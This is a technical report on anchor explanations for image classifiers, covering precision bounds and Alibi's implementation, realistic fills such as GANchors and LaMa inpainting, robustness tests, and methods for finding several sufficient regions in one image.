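With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.996. If every copy keeps the label, p̂ is 1 and the divergence reduces to ln(1/0.95), or 0.0513. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0513 gives 58.4, so 59 agreements in a row are enough. A direct calculation agrees with this, since a rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would produce 59 agreements in a row with probability 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8 per cent, which is just under δ.

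The test needs many more copies when there are a few failures. At an observed precision of 0.98, the divergence is only 0.01214, so the search needs about 247 copies.

| Observed precision | Copies needed, KL bound | Copies needed, Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 122 | 937 |
| 0.98 | 247 | 1,665 |
| 0.97 | 614 | 3,745 |
| 0.96 | 2,659 | 14,979 |

These figures are too optimistic for a real search because they apply to one rule and one sample size chosen in advance. The search picks the best-looking rule out of many and checks the bounds repeatedly. If 15 candidates all have a true precision of just under 0.95 and their samples are independent, the chance that at least one scores 59 out of 59 is about 53 per cent.

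Implementations allow for this with a larger safety term. In Alibi's source code, published by Seldon, the term for comparing K candidates in round t is

$$\beta=\ln\frac{405.5\,K\,t^{1.1}}{\delta}+\ln\ln\frac{405.5\,K\,t^{1.1}}{\delta}$$

With 15 candidates in the first round and δ = 0.05, β is 14.2, compared with 3.0 in the beagle calculation. The bounds depend on β/n, so separating the muzzle from the ear would take at least 4.7 times as many copies.

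Alibi uses a smaller term for the precision test, ln((1 + (B − 1)m)/δ), where m is the number of superpixels. With B = 10, m = 15 and δ = 0.05, the term equals 7.9, and a rule would need 155 agreements in a row to push its lower bound above 0.95. At Alibi's default beam width of 1, the term shrinks to the simple version, ln(1/δ), which makes no allowance for choosing among candidates.

The code also relaxes the test itself, accepting a rule if its observed precision is at least τ and the lower bound exceeds τ − 0.05. At the image explainer's defaults, the observed precision must be at least 0.95 and the lower bound above 0.90, and 138 copies can be enough to meet both conditions. The reference page for Seldon's image explainer describes the resulting precision as at least the threshold with confidence 1 − δ. For a threshold of 0.95, the code supports that confidence only for a precision of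 0.90, even before accounting for the problem of choosing among candidates.

The code applies a stricter criterion to rules with an observed precision below τ, drawing more copies only if the rule's upper bound is at least τ + 0.05, which is 1 when τ is 0.95. In practice, it therefore rejects a rule with an observed precision of 0.94 without drawing more copies, although the rule's true precision might be 0.96. The search then adds another superpixel, which makes the anchor longer than necessary.

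A user who needs the stricter guarantee can retest the final anchor on new copies. The rule is fixed by then, so the simple calculation is valid if the user chooses the sample size in advance.

### Settings and their effects

Alibi's defaults for images make the search faster and looser than the one Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2018.

| Setting | Name in Alibi | 2018 paper | Alibi, images | Effect of a higher value |
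|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ, precision threshold | threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 | more reliable but usually longer anchors; more queries |
| δ, risk of error | delta | 0.05 | 0.1 | fewer copies; less confidence |
| ε, tolerance | tau | 0.1 | 0.15 | quicker but less careful choice of candidates |
| B, beam width | beam_size | 10 | 1 | wider search; more queries |
| copies per update | batch_size | 1 | 100 | fewer rounds; may draw more copies than needed |

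Seldon's reference page for the underlying search, *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base*, lists the paper's values for δ and ε, so the looser values come from the image explainer. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the shortest run of agreements that passes the simple test from 59 to 45.

The precision test for candidates does not use the tolerance ε, so a high value cannot turn an imprecise rule into a valid anchor, but it can make the search follow a worse candidate. At Alibi's default of 0.15, KL-LUCB could choose the chest (0.63) over the muzzle (0.74) and still meet its guarantee. With a very low ε, two nearly equal candidates may take a huge number of copies to separate. For such cases, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend raising ε or δ, or capping the number of copies. Their own explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and they left studying how the settings affect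 the results to later work.

Alibi reuses copies to save queries. It begins with 100 copies in which no superpixel has to be visible. If at least 99 of them keep the label, the default settings return the empty rule. Otherwise, Alibi estimates each superpixel's precision starting with the copies in which it happened to be visible, about 50 of the 100. Later rounds work the same way, so the estimate for a pair starts with the copies from its parent rule in which the added superpixel happened to be visible.

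Users can also limit the length of the anchor. If no rule within the limit passes, the code issues a warning and returns the rule it estimates to be the most precise. The documentation incorrectly says that the code returns the rule with the highest coverage. Anyone who sets a limit should check the reported precision before treating the result as an anchor.

### Does the search pick the right features?

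Lopardo and colleagues found that the original researchers' code selects rules for being short rather than for their measured coverage. They also examined whether its anchors contain the words that matter, using models simple enough for the right answer to be known. To make proofs possible, they replaced the step-by-step search with an exhaustive one that considers every set of words that reaches the threshold, keeps the shortest sets, and chooses the most precise of those. In their experiments, the exhaustive version gave very similar results to the original code.

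The proofs show that a word never appears in the anchor if the classifier ignores it. They also show that for a linear classifier, which adds up a weighted score for each word, the anchor starts with the words that contribute most to the prediction. A word's contribution is its coefficient in the classifier multiplied by a factor that is higher for rare words. In experiments with neural networks, the anchors similarly favoured the words the output was most sensitive to, after the same adjustment for rarity.

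An anchor can omit a word that the classifier requires if the word occurs often enough, because the method hides each occurrence separately with a probability of 0.5. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" only when two particular words are both present, and one of them occurs five times. All five occurrences disappear in only one copy in 32, so an anchor containing only the other word has a precision of 0.97 and passes the precision threshold. The same can happen in a photograph if five superpixels show similar patches of fur and the classifier needs at least one of them.

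Lopardo and colleagues also prove that small errors in estimating precision do not change the exhaustive version's answer when the best rule is clearly ahead. With a threshold of 0.95, the best rule must have a precision of at least 0.9875, and every other qualifying rule of the same length must have a precision of at most 0.9625. Estimates that are off by less than 0.0125 then give the same anchor, provided the threshold is slightly stricter to allow for the error.

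Many predictions have no single best anchor. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, a shorter account of the same work, that several anchors may qualify when a prediction is easy, and that the original code picks one at random. Two runs on the same input can therefore produce different explanations. Alibi lets the user fix the random seed, which makes the result repeatable but does not make the chosen anchor better than the others.

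Alibi measures coverage using 10,000 copies, but this rarely changes the outcome for images. With a beam width of 1, the search stops at the first rule that passes, because it discards every extension of that rule. With a wider beam, it may find several valid anchors of the same length, and therefore the same true coverage, so the choice between them depends on random variation in the copies.

### Reusing earlier searches

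Even with these optimizations, the search is slow for large models. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 61 seconds per photograph for YOLOv8, an image model, and 513 seconds per text for Llama 3 8B, a language model used to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Sampling altered copies takes most of that time.

MAnchors saves work by reusing earlier explanations. When it explains an input from scratch, it stores an intermediate rule from the search with a precision of about 0.8. For a new photograph, it searches the stored inputs for a similar one. If it finds one, it replaces each superpixel in the stored rule with the most similar superpixel in the new photograph. For example, it might replace one cat's ears with another's. It then removes superpixels that contribute little and continues the normal search from this rule until the precision reaches the threshold.

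Yu and colleagues tested MAnchors on tables, text and images, but not on visual question answering. For 2,000 photographs from ten ImageNet categories, it used 47 per cent fewer samples and cut the average time to 32 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times. The speed-up was largest for Llama, at 8.74 times. It was 1.69 times for a simpler text classifier and between 1.76 and 2.11 times for three models that predict income from tabular data.

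The anchors for Llama grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average, while their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. This can happen when the stored input is not similar enough to the new one, because the search then starts with poorly chosen features and has to add others to compensate. The benefit also depends on having many similar inputs to explain, so there is none for someone explaining a single photograph. Yu and colleagues found that the memory took up to 100 inputs per category to fill.

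All these runs used δ = 0.6. Yu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the method's defaults, but the 2018 paper used 0.05 and Alibi's image explainer uses 0.1. Under their definition, δ = 0.6 requires only 40 per cent confidence that an anchor reaches the threshold. In the simple test, ten agreements in a row would be enough, compared with 59 at δ = 0.05. Searches with the usual settings would probably take longer than reported, and the speed-up could differ.

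## What fills the hidden regions, and how far the guarantee reaches

A precision of 0.95 describes only the copies that the software made, and the classifier probably saw nothing like those collages and flat patches of colour in training. A high precision might mean that the classifier relies on the dog's muzzle, but it might also reflect how the classifier treats such pictures.

### How a classifier treats a picture with holes

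A convolutional network, the type of classifier in the zebra and beagle examples, cannot ignore a blacked-out part of a picture as a person can, because it slides its filters across the whole image and needs pixel values everywhere. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified ImageNet photographs as they covered them with more and more black squares of 16 by 16 pixels. With a quarter of the picture covered, the predictions had largely lost any relation to the original label. With half of it covered at random, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

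The label often changed even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first. They concluded that ResNet-50 was responding to the pattern of squares rather than to what was still visible. They reached similar conclusions with other fills and with superpixels. When they ran LIME with eight different fill colours, the regions it ranked highest under one colour matched those under another barely more than random rankings would.

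Jain and colleagues did not test anchors, but the same bias could distort them in two ways. If black patches change the prediction from "beagle" to "jigsaw puzzle", the copy counts as a failure even though the visible region may contain plenty of evidence for a beagle. The search then adds superpixels that the prediction doesn't need. If the original photograph shows a jigsaw puzzle, the patches help preserve the label, so almost any rule could pass.

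A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, so it can leave some out. In the same experiments, a transformer that left out the hidden patches mostly kept its prediction or switched to a related class. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares blacked out also reduced the problem. Neither remedy suits a black box, because dropping patches requires access to the model's inner workings and retraining produces a different model from the one the user wants to explain.

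### The case for random photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues did not explain why they considered random photographs more robust than grey or dark patches. A likely reason is that a photograph, unlike a grey patch, may contain a competing object, such as a car that pulls the classifier towards "car". Preserving the prediction "zebra" against many such backgrounds is therefore a harder test for a region.

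In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues called the image distribution "quite unrealistic" and listed realistic perturbations among the open problems. They also conceded that the image explanations had led to some insight but could not be compared across images. If the anchor has four superpixels in one photograph and two in another, the first prediction does not necessarily need more evidence than the second.

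### GANchors: searching for a realistic surrounding

In *GANchors*, David, Keane and Noh (2019) did not trust explanations based on such collages. They argued that although both parts of a collage come from real photographs, the combination is an outlier, and the classifier's output may result from unexplained interactions between the parts. They replaced the second photograph with a picture made to fit the anchor.

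Their method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, and the discriminator tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. After training, each latent vector corresponds to a more or less realistic picture. To make one altered copy for a candidate anchor, GANchors takes four steps:

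1. Keep the pixels of the candidate's superpixels and blank out the rest. Call the result x̂.
2. Draw a random latent vector v and generate a complete picture, G(v).
3. Compare G(v) with x̂ inside the kept region only, and adjust v by gradient descent until the mismatch is small enough.
4. Paste the original pixels of the kept region into the generated picture and send the result to the classifier.

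If M is a mask with a 1 for every kept pixel and a 0 for every other pixel, the finished copy y is

$$y=(1-M)\,G(v)+\hat{x}\quad\text{where}\quad \lVert \hat{x}-M\,G(v)\rVert<\xi$$

The limit ξ sets how closely the generated picture must match the kept region before the paste. Different starting vectors usually lead to different pictures, which provides the variety needed to estimate precision. The gradients pass through the generator but not the classifier, so the classifier can remain a black box.

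Step 3 stops as soon as the mismatch between a copy and the anchor falls below the limit ξ, so most copies barely meet it. David and colleagues therefore also drew stricter limits at random, making very strict ones rare because fewer generated pictures can meet them.

They first tried the method on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a classifier that was 99 per cent accurate. They chose one test image of each digit, divided each image into exactly 15 segments with quickshift, and ran every method three times per image. The baseline, "random stitching", is the fill from the 2018 paper.

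| Fill | Segments in the anchor | Precision | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stitching | 4.2 | 0.982 | 0.08 |
| Generated, random starting vectors | 1.87 | 0.987 | 4.46 |
| Generated, starting vectors from an encoder | 1.63 | 0.993 | 1.62 |

The first version of the generated fill took almost 35 minutes per explanation, even though it adjusted 64 latent vectors at once. Most of the delay came from layers in the generator that rescale their inputs using averages stored during training. These averages did not suit the vectors the search produced, and recomputing them for each batch cut the time to 4.46 minutes. The encoder, a small extra network, receives the masked digit and proposes eight different latent vectors as starting points. Even with these starting points, the search took about 20 times as long as random stitching.

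David and colleagues present the higher precision as an advantage, but each figure in that column was measured on a different set of copies. A rule that scores 0.993 on generated digits may score lower on collages. The difference in size is more informative, because every search had to meet its own precision requirement and the generated fills met theirs with fewer than half as many segments. The averages are rough, though, since they cover only ten digits.

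For a second test, they trained a classifier to decide whether a person in a portrait was smiling, and it was 93 per cent accurate on validation images. The portraits came from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, and each had about ten SLIC superpixels. Most of the anchors they displayed covered the lower face, the mouth or both. All of these had an estimated precision of 1.0, and they tended to be smaller than anchors found with the original fill. The researchers tried values of the limit ξ from 0.01 to 0.15 and chose one by eye, because a strict limit slowed the search and made the generated faces too similar to test the anchor properly.

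GANchors switched to faces because ImageNet, the source of the classes "zebra" and "beagle", proved too varied. The best ImageNet generators needed a class label as input, and they rarely produced a picture that matched the kept region when the class was chosen at random. The encoder failed on faces, producing blurry portraits that all looked alike. GANchors therefore needs a good generator for the classifier's kind of image, and in 2019 few kinds of image had one.

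### When the fill puts the object back

A realistic fill creates a problem that a random photograph does not. If the kept segment contains a curve found only in handwritten 2s, the generator will complete it as a 2, and the classifier will output "2". David and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their explanations, because the segments in an anchor may determine the prediction or may only be correlated with other pixels that do.

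In the three-patch dog example from the start of the report, the classifier never outputs "dog" unless the muzzle is visible, and "ears visible" has a precision of only 0.5. Suppose a generator now fills the hidden patches. It has learned that ears usually come with a muzzle, so it draws a muzzle in 99 of every 100 copies. The classifier labels every copy with both ears and a muzzle "dog", so the precision of "ears visible" rises to 0.99. The rule becomes a valid anchor even though it leaves out the one patch that the classifier always requires.

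The same doubt applies to the smile anchors. Given a smiling mouth, a generator will probably add raised cheeks and narrowed eyes, so the mouth could be an anchor with a precision of 1.0 even for a classifier that used only the cheeks. This anchor would help someone predict the classifier's output on ordinary portraits, but it would mislead someone looking for the pixels that the classifier uses. Random stitching is better at separating a region from its usual surroundings, but it produces unnatural images.

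Realistic copies can also expose a weak anchor. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s and computed anchors made of individual pixels for 50 test images, with a precision threshold of 0.95. They then learned a probability distribution over the digit images and, for each anchor, drew 10,000 samples that matched its pixels. On average, the classifier gave the original label to only 66 per cent of the samples, not far above chance with two classes. Their own method, which uses the learned distribution to choose the pixels, reached 86 per cent with the same number of pixels and 99 per cent with ten pixels.

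Two differences in method may explain the apparent contradiction with GANchors, where realistic fills made anchors easier to find. Wang and colleagues kept the anchors from the usual search and changed only the copies used to test them, whereas David and colleagues searched again with the new copies. The units also differ. One of 15 segments in an MNIST image fixes about 52 pixels, often a recognisable piece of a stroke, while with only a handful of scattered pixels fixed, a realistic generator can still draw either digit.

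For census data, Wang and colleagues' anchors held in 98 per cent of realistic samples, so the gap varies with the kind of input. Using a realistic distribution does not by itself make anchors precise or short, either. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested anchors for decision trees on tabular data, using copies that followed the data distribution and copies drawn uniformly. In both cases, the anchors were neither precise nor short, and they often included features that the tree did not use in its decision.

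### Photorealistic inpainting

Inpainting software fills a hole in a photograph with content that fits the rest. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used it to replace the grey and blurred patches in several explanation methods, including LIME. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, updated that version of LIME with LaMa, a newer inpainting network that is fast enough to make the thousand or so copies of an image that LIME needs.

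Their motivating example was a photograph that Inception V3 labelled "band-aid". They tried eight ways of choosing a single fill colour, such as the mean of the superpixel, the mean of its neighbours, or black. LIME ranked the plaster as the most important region with LaMa, but not with any of the eight. A flat colour fails when it resembles what it replaces or when the outline of the patch reveals the object.

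Lindl and colleagues measured realism by calculating the Fréchet inception distance between 50,000 altered copies and 10,000 real photographs. This score compares the activations that two sets of images produce inside Inception V3, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. LaMa scored 6.7, flat patches of mean colour 30.5, and the inpainting network from the earlier version of LIME 56.5, so by this measure the older network's fills were less realistic than the flat patches.

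LaMa improved the explanations less than it improved the pictures. To score the explanations, the researchers cropped each photograph to the regions ranked as important and checked how well Inception V3 recognised the object. Lower scores are better, and the best average with LaMa was −1.82, against −1.63 for ordinary LIME. That gap is small compared with the variation between photographs, since the middle half of the LaMa scores spanned 1.07. Repeated runs also agreed with each other slightly less when LaMa filled the hidden regions than when mean colours did (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

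LaMa can also restore hidden objects. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left thin traces of their edges visible, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the mask by eight pixels removed the traces, so LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. Across 100 photographs, widening the mask by three pixels gave the best average score.

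Lindl and colleagues leave other explanation methods to future work, but their results suggest that using LaMa with anchors would add a manageable amount of time. On their hardware, LaMa added about eight seconds to a LIME explanation, or eight milliseconds per copy. At that rate, the 1,900 queries in the beagle comparison would take about 15 seconds longer.

Widening the mask is harder with anchors, because an anchor's superpixels must stay visible. In the cat photograph from Seldon's documentation, the average superpixel has the area of a 77-by-77-pixel square. If the software hid everything around a square of that size and widened the mask by eight pixels, the mask would cover 37 per cent of the region that should stay visible. Widening it by three pixels would cover 15 per cent. Without widening, the anchor's edges could help LaMa rebuild the rest of the cat.

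The size of the hidden area also matters. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to repaint important regions as the classifier's second choice of label. It repaints at most half the picture, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just adds another object. With 15 superpixels of equal size and an anchor of three, Alibi's default settings hide 40 per cent of the picture on average, but about one copy in five has more than half hidden. The original fill, which replaces everything outside the anchor, would always hide more than half.

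The best inpainting model seems to depend on the images. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared four models on drone photographs for a seal detector. They found that LaMa often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and chose Stable Diffusion after inspecting the results by eye.

A text description can also stop the fill from restoring the object. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026), a study of visual question answering, gives a second model the masked image, the question and the correct answer. That model lists items that should or should not appear in order to make the answer false, and Stable Diffusion fills the region to match. An anchor that survived such fills would have passed a demanding test, but its precision would be measured on pictures made to change the answer and could be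 far lower than on ordinary photographs.

### Anchors under a thousand overlays

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) ran the most direct stress test of image anchors in *VERIX*, which introduces a competing method that uses logical verification. They computed anchors for 100 MNIST digits and 100 traffic signs from the German GTSRB dataset, then laid each anchor over other images from the same dataset and checked whether the classifier's label changed. After 1,000 overlays per anchor, only 37 of the MNIST anchors and 15 of the traffic-sign anchors were still "robust".

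These poor figures come from a stricter test than the precision of 0.95 that the method promises. Wu and colleagues count an anchor as robust only if the prediction stays unchanged across all 1,000 overlays. An anchor with a precision of exactly 0.95 has a 60 per cent chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of surviving ten independent overlays and a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100. The table compares the reported number of survivors with the number expected if all 100 anchors had the same precision.

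| Overlays per anchor | MNIST survivors | Traffic-sign survivors | Expected at 0.95 | Expected at 0.99 | Expected at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 | 60 | 90 | 99 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 | 0.6 | 37 | 90 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 | 0 | 0.7 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 37 |

Both collections did better at every stage than anchors that only just met the threshold would have. No single precision fits either column, so precision must have varied widely among the anchors. The 37 MNIST anchors that survived all 1,000 overlays probably had precision above 0.997, while others failed within the first ten overlays.

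The results therefore neither refute nor confirm the guarantee. If 15 of the MNIST anchors had kept the label in only half of the overlays, nearly all of them would have failed within the first ten, which would also leave about 85 that did not fail. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing how many of the 1,000 labels changed for each anchor. An anchor with 30 changed labels has an estimated precision of 0.97 and meets the guarantee, while one with 300 does not.

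The failures can still matter in practice. In one example, the anchor for a "keep right" sign was laid over a different background, and the classifier labelled the result "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence. The anchors were also large, covering on average about 63 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST image and 54 per cent in a traffic sign. Wu and colleagues report 100 per cent robustness for their own explanations, but only against small changes to the pixels outside the explanation (up to 5 per cent for MNIST and 0.5 per cent for traffic signs), so the figure does not mean that those explanations would hold under the overlays.

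Part of the disagreement is over what makes a region sufficient. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) distinguishes three standards. Baseline sufficiency requires the label to stay the same under one fixed fill, probabilistic sufficiency requires it to stay the same with high probability when the fill is drawn from a stated distribution, and robust sufficiency requires it to stay the same under every change within a stated range. Anchors are meant to meet the probabilistic standard, but Wu and colleagues tested them against something closer to the robust one.

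Passing the baseline standard can mean very little. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "ladybug". A small set of its pixels, with everything else masked, gets the same label, but restoring just 20 more original pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The paper therefore also defines a stricter kind of explanation that must hold under several fills. A user of anchors can apply the same idea by keeping the anchor fixed, making new copies with a second fill, and reporting precision separately for each fill.

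## Several sufficient regions in one image

An anchor that holds under several fills is a well-tested sufficient region, but the photograph may contain others. The model might give the same label when the anchor's superpixels are hidden and other superpixels are visible.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

A region is sufficient if the model keeps its label when only that region is visible. It is necessary if the model changes its label when only that region is hidden. Two hypothetical classifiers show why an anchor cannot establish that a region is necessary.

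| Face visible | Body visible | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | dog | dog |
| yes | no | dog | dog |
| no | yes | dog | other |
| no | no | other | other |

If the four copies are equally likely, the rule "face visible" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5 for both classifiers, so an anchor search could return it for either. Classifier B needs the face, but classifier A gives the same label when only the body is visible. A single query on the copy with the face hidden and the body visible would tell them apart. The search may have already tested this copy while evaluating other rules, but the anchor does not include the result.

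Classifier A's label changes only when both the face and the body are hidden, so the smallest necessary region is the two together. More generally, if a model always keeps its label when more of a photograph is shown, a necessary region must overlap with every sufficient one. A photograph with many separate sufficient regions therefore has no small necessary region.

The number of sufficient regions can be enormous in theory. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, count only minimal regions, which contain no smaller sufficient region. No minimal region can contain another, so a photograph with n units has at most

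$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

of them. For 15 superpixels, the limit is 6,435. A classifier that only checks whether about half the picture is green would reach it on an all-green picture, because any half will do. The counts for real classifiers are far lower.

### Finding more than one region

Shitole, Fuxin and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for several sufficient regions in each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and set the hidden patches to zero. A set of patches counted as sufficient if VGGNet, a convolutional network, kept at least 90 per cent of its confidence in the original label.

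Their beam search starts from the most heavily weighted patches on an attention map, a heat map of how strongly each part of the picture influences the output. In each round, it extends every set by one patch, trying each of the 15 highest-weighted patches that the set doesn't already contain, and keeps the sets with the highest confidence. Because the fill is fixed, each set needs only one query, whereas an anchor search needs dozens or hundreds. But the attention map requires the network's gradients, so the method does not work on a black box.

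About 80 per cent of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. With a beam width of 15, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per photograph when no two could share a patch, and 4.51 when any two could share one. The lower average does not match their own breakdown, in which 79 per cent of photographs have exactly one separate region, 15 per cent have two, and 3 per cent have three or four. That is an average of about 1.2. The headline figure of two is therefore doubtful, although the breakdown does show that some photographs have more than one.

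To present the regions, the researchers draw a structured attention graph (SAG). It starts with three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each region, the graph shows what remains after removing one patch, then another, and the network's confidence at each step. If confidence drops steeply, the removed patch is essential to that particular region. The graph stops branching where confidence falls below 40 per cent.

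MULTEX, the tool by Chockler and colleagues, needs no gradients and no fixed grid. It first builds a map of how much each pixel contributes to the label:

1. Divide the photograph at random into four parts and query the classifier with different combinations of them masked.
2. Give more "responsibility" to parts that help preserve the label, and divide those parts further.
3. Repeat the process from new random divisions, 20 times in the reported experiments, and combine the maps.

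MULTEX then places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and masks everything outside it. If the label disappears, the tool enlarges the circle, and if that fails, it moves the circle towards pixels with more responsibility. Once a circle preserves the label, MULTEX adds the circle's pixels in order of responsibility until there are enough to preserve the label, and keeps only those. After many searches, it selects regions that overlap no more than the user allows.

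Chockler and colleagues ran both tools on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50 and allowed no overlap between regions. The table shows the share of photographs with each number of regions.

| Separate regions found | SAG, 90% of original confidence | MULTEX, 90% of original confidence | MULTEX, same top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% | 8% |
| 2 | 19% | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 27% |
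| 4 or more | 5% | 4% | 47% |

The definition of "sufficient" matters more here than the choice of tool. MULTEX found several sufficient regions in 48 per cent of the photographs when a region had to retain 90 per cent of the confidence, and in 92 per cent when it only had to keep the same top label, as an anchor's copies do. These percentages do not carry over directly to anchors, which use random copies instead of a fixed fill, but they suggest that a single anchor often leaves out other sufficient regions.

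Chockler and colleagues also criticise SAG for accepting regions where another label scores higher than the original. This is a minor problem at SAG's default setting, where 94 per cent of its ImageNet regions produced the original label. The share fell to 2 per cent when Chockler's team lowered the confidence threshold to 1 per cent of the original, but that is far from how SAG's developers used it. MULTEX's regions covered about 8 per cent of the picture on average, compared with 14 per cent for SAG, but MULTEX took 15 seconds per photograph, compared with SAG's 10.

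Finding several sufficient regions can expose errors that a single region would miss. ResNet50 labeled one photograph of a tennis player "racket". MULTEX found two sufficient regions that included part of the racket and a third that showed only the player's shorts. The network's confidence was 0.25 for the shorts and 0.23 for each of the other two regions.

### From single photographs to a class

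Regions from different photographs are hard to compare because their superpixels do not correspond. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) makes them comparable by giving the superpixels part names such as "head" and "wing". People label the parts in a small sample of photographs, 15 per cent of each class in the paper's bird and car datasets. For every other photograph, the software finds a similar labelled one, matches the two using features from a neural network, and copies the part names.

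A beam search like SAG's then finds several sufficient regions in each photograph, and the software translates them into combinations of parts, such as "head, wing and beak". To describe a whole class, it repeatedly picks the combination that covers the most photographs not yet covered. Suppose "head and beak" is sufficient in 50 of 100 photographs of bee-eaters, "head and wing" in 45, and "tail and wing" in 30. The software picks "head and beak" first. If 40 of the 45 "head and wing" photographs are among those 50, that combination adds only five. The software then picks "tail and wing" next if it adds more than five.

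The result is a short list of alternatives for the class, which a single anchor cannot provide. But a combination that covers half the photographs may not be sufficient in the other half. The same list may also fit several classes, as Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge, since many birds have a visible head and beak. The software also makes errors when naming the segments, and it named 84 per cent of them correctly across 158 categories with known parts.

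Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules about how parts relate, such as "head above body". These rules covered more photographs than the plain lists of parts on the bird and car datasets, but fewer on ImageNet.

### Pixel sets that are sufficient and necessary

MULTEX builds on ReX, a tool from the same research group that looks for a single minimal sufficient pixel set. ReX ranks the pixels by responsibility and adds them to a blank picture, highest first, until the classifier outputs the original label. The set is approximately minimal, because finding an exactly minimal one is computationally intractable.

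A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label even if the classifier's confidence in that label is low. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60 from the full image, but only 0.04 from the sufficient pixels alone. Washbasin still ranked first because the confidence was spread over a thousand possible labels.

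The paper therefore extends ReX to find "complete" sets of pixels, which are both sufficient and necessary. The software adds each pixel to a blank picture and masks the same pixel in the original. It stops when the network gives the first picture the label with enough confidence and no longer gives it to the second. For the washbasin, ResNet50 recognised the complete set with a confidence of 0.76 and labelled the rest of the photograph "toilet seat". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, masking the complete set, which included the muzzle, changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. This suggests the network used these pixels to tell the two monkeys apart rather than to recognise a monkey.

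Across three models and three datasets, sufficient sets averaged about 4 per cent of the image, while matching the original confidence exactly required about 53 per cent. Computing all the sets took around 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet, and around 16 seconds for Swin, a transformer.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, report that none of their brain scans or photographs of skin lesions had several sufficient regions, possibly because the evidence for disease is often confined to one spot. To investigate what would change a "healthy" prediction, they take each healthy-looking image and find the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased. They then shift the pixels in a small area of the healthy-looking image towards the pixel values in the diseased image's sufficient or complete set until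 the label changes.

With complete sets, this changed the label of 85 per cent of 560 brain scans and 67 per cent of 277 skin images, while keeping the altered images close to the originals on two measures of image similarity. The altered area does not have to look like real disease, because the purpose is to show an auditor how small a change is enough to alter the classifier's output.

### Comparing architectures

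If models need different amounts of a picture, the size of their pixel sets could reveal how they work. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 models, three from each of five architectures. Each range below spans the averages of one architecture's three models, and accuracy is for the 500 photographs that had known labels.

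| Architecture | Share of picture in the sufficient set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 23–25% | 80–84% |
| ResNet-152 | 13–14% | 83–84% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 10–16% | 87–90% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5–8% | 88–89% |
| EVA (large vision transformer) | 5–7% | 89% |

The zebra and beagle anchors explained an Inception model, so a newer architecture might well have kept those labels with much less of the animal visible. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest that the very small sets of ConvNeXt and EVA may indicate overfitting. They also consider that these models may cope better with mostly blank pictures. The experiment used only one fill, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

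The sets also lay in different places. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of both sets, so identical sets score 1. The average coefficient between the best models of different architectures ranged from 0.14 (EVA and Inception) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and ViT). Differences in size explain part of the low overlap. A set covering 5.4 per cent of the picture would score only 0.38 against one covering 23 per cent, even if it lay entirely inside the larger set.

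The comparison is also harder to interpret because an image can contain several sufficient pixel sets, and the study used only the highest-ranked one for each model. Two models could both recognize a dog from either its face or its body, but rank the two differently and so appear to rely on different evidence. Showing each model the other's pixel set would test this directly.

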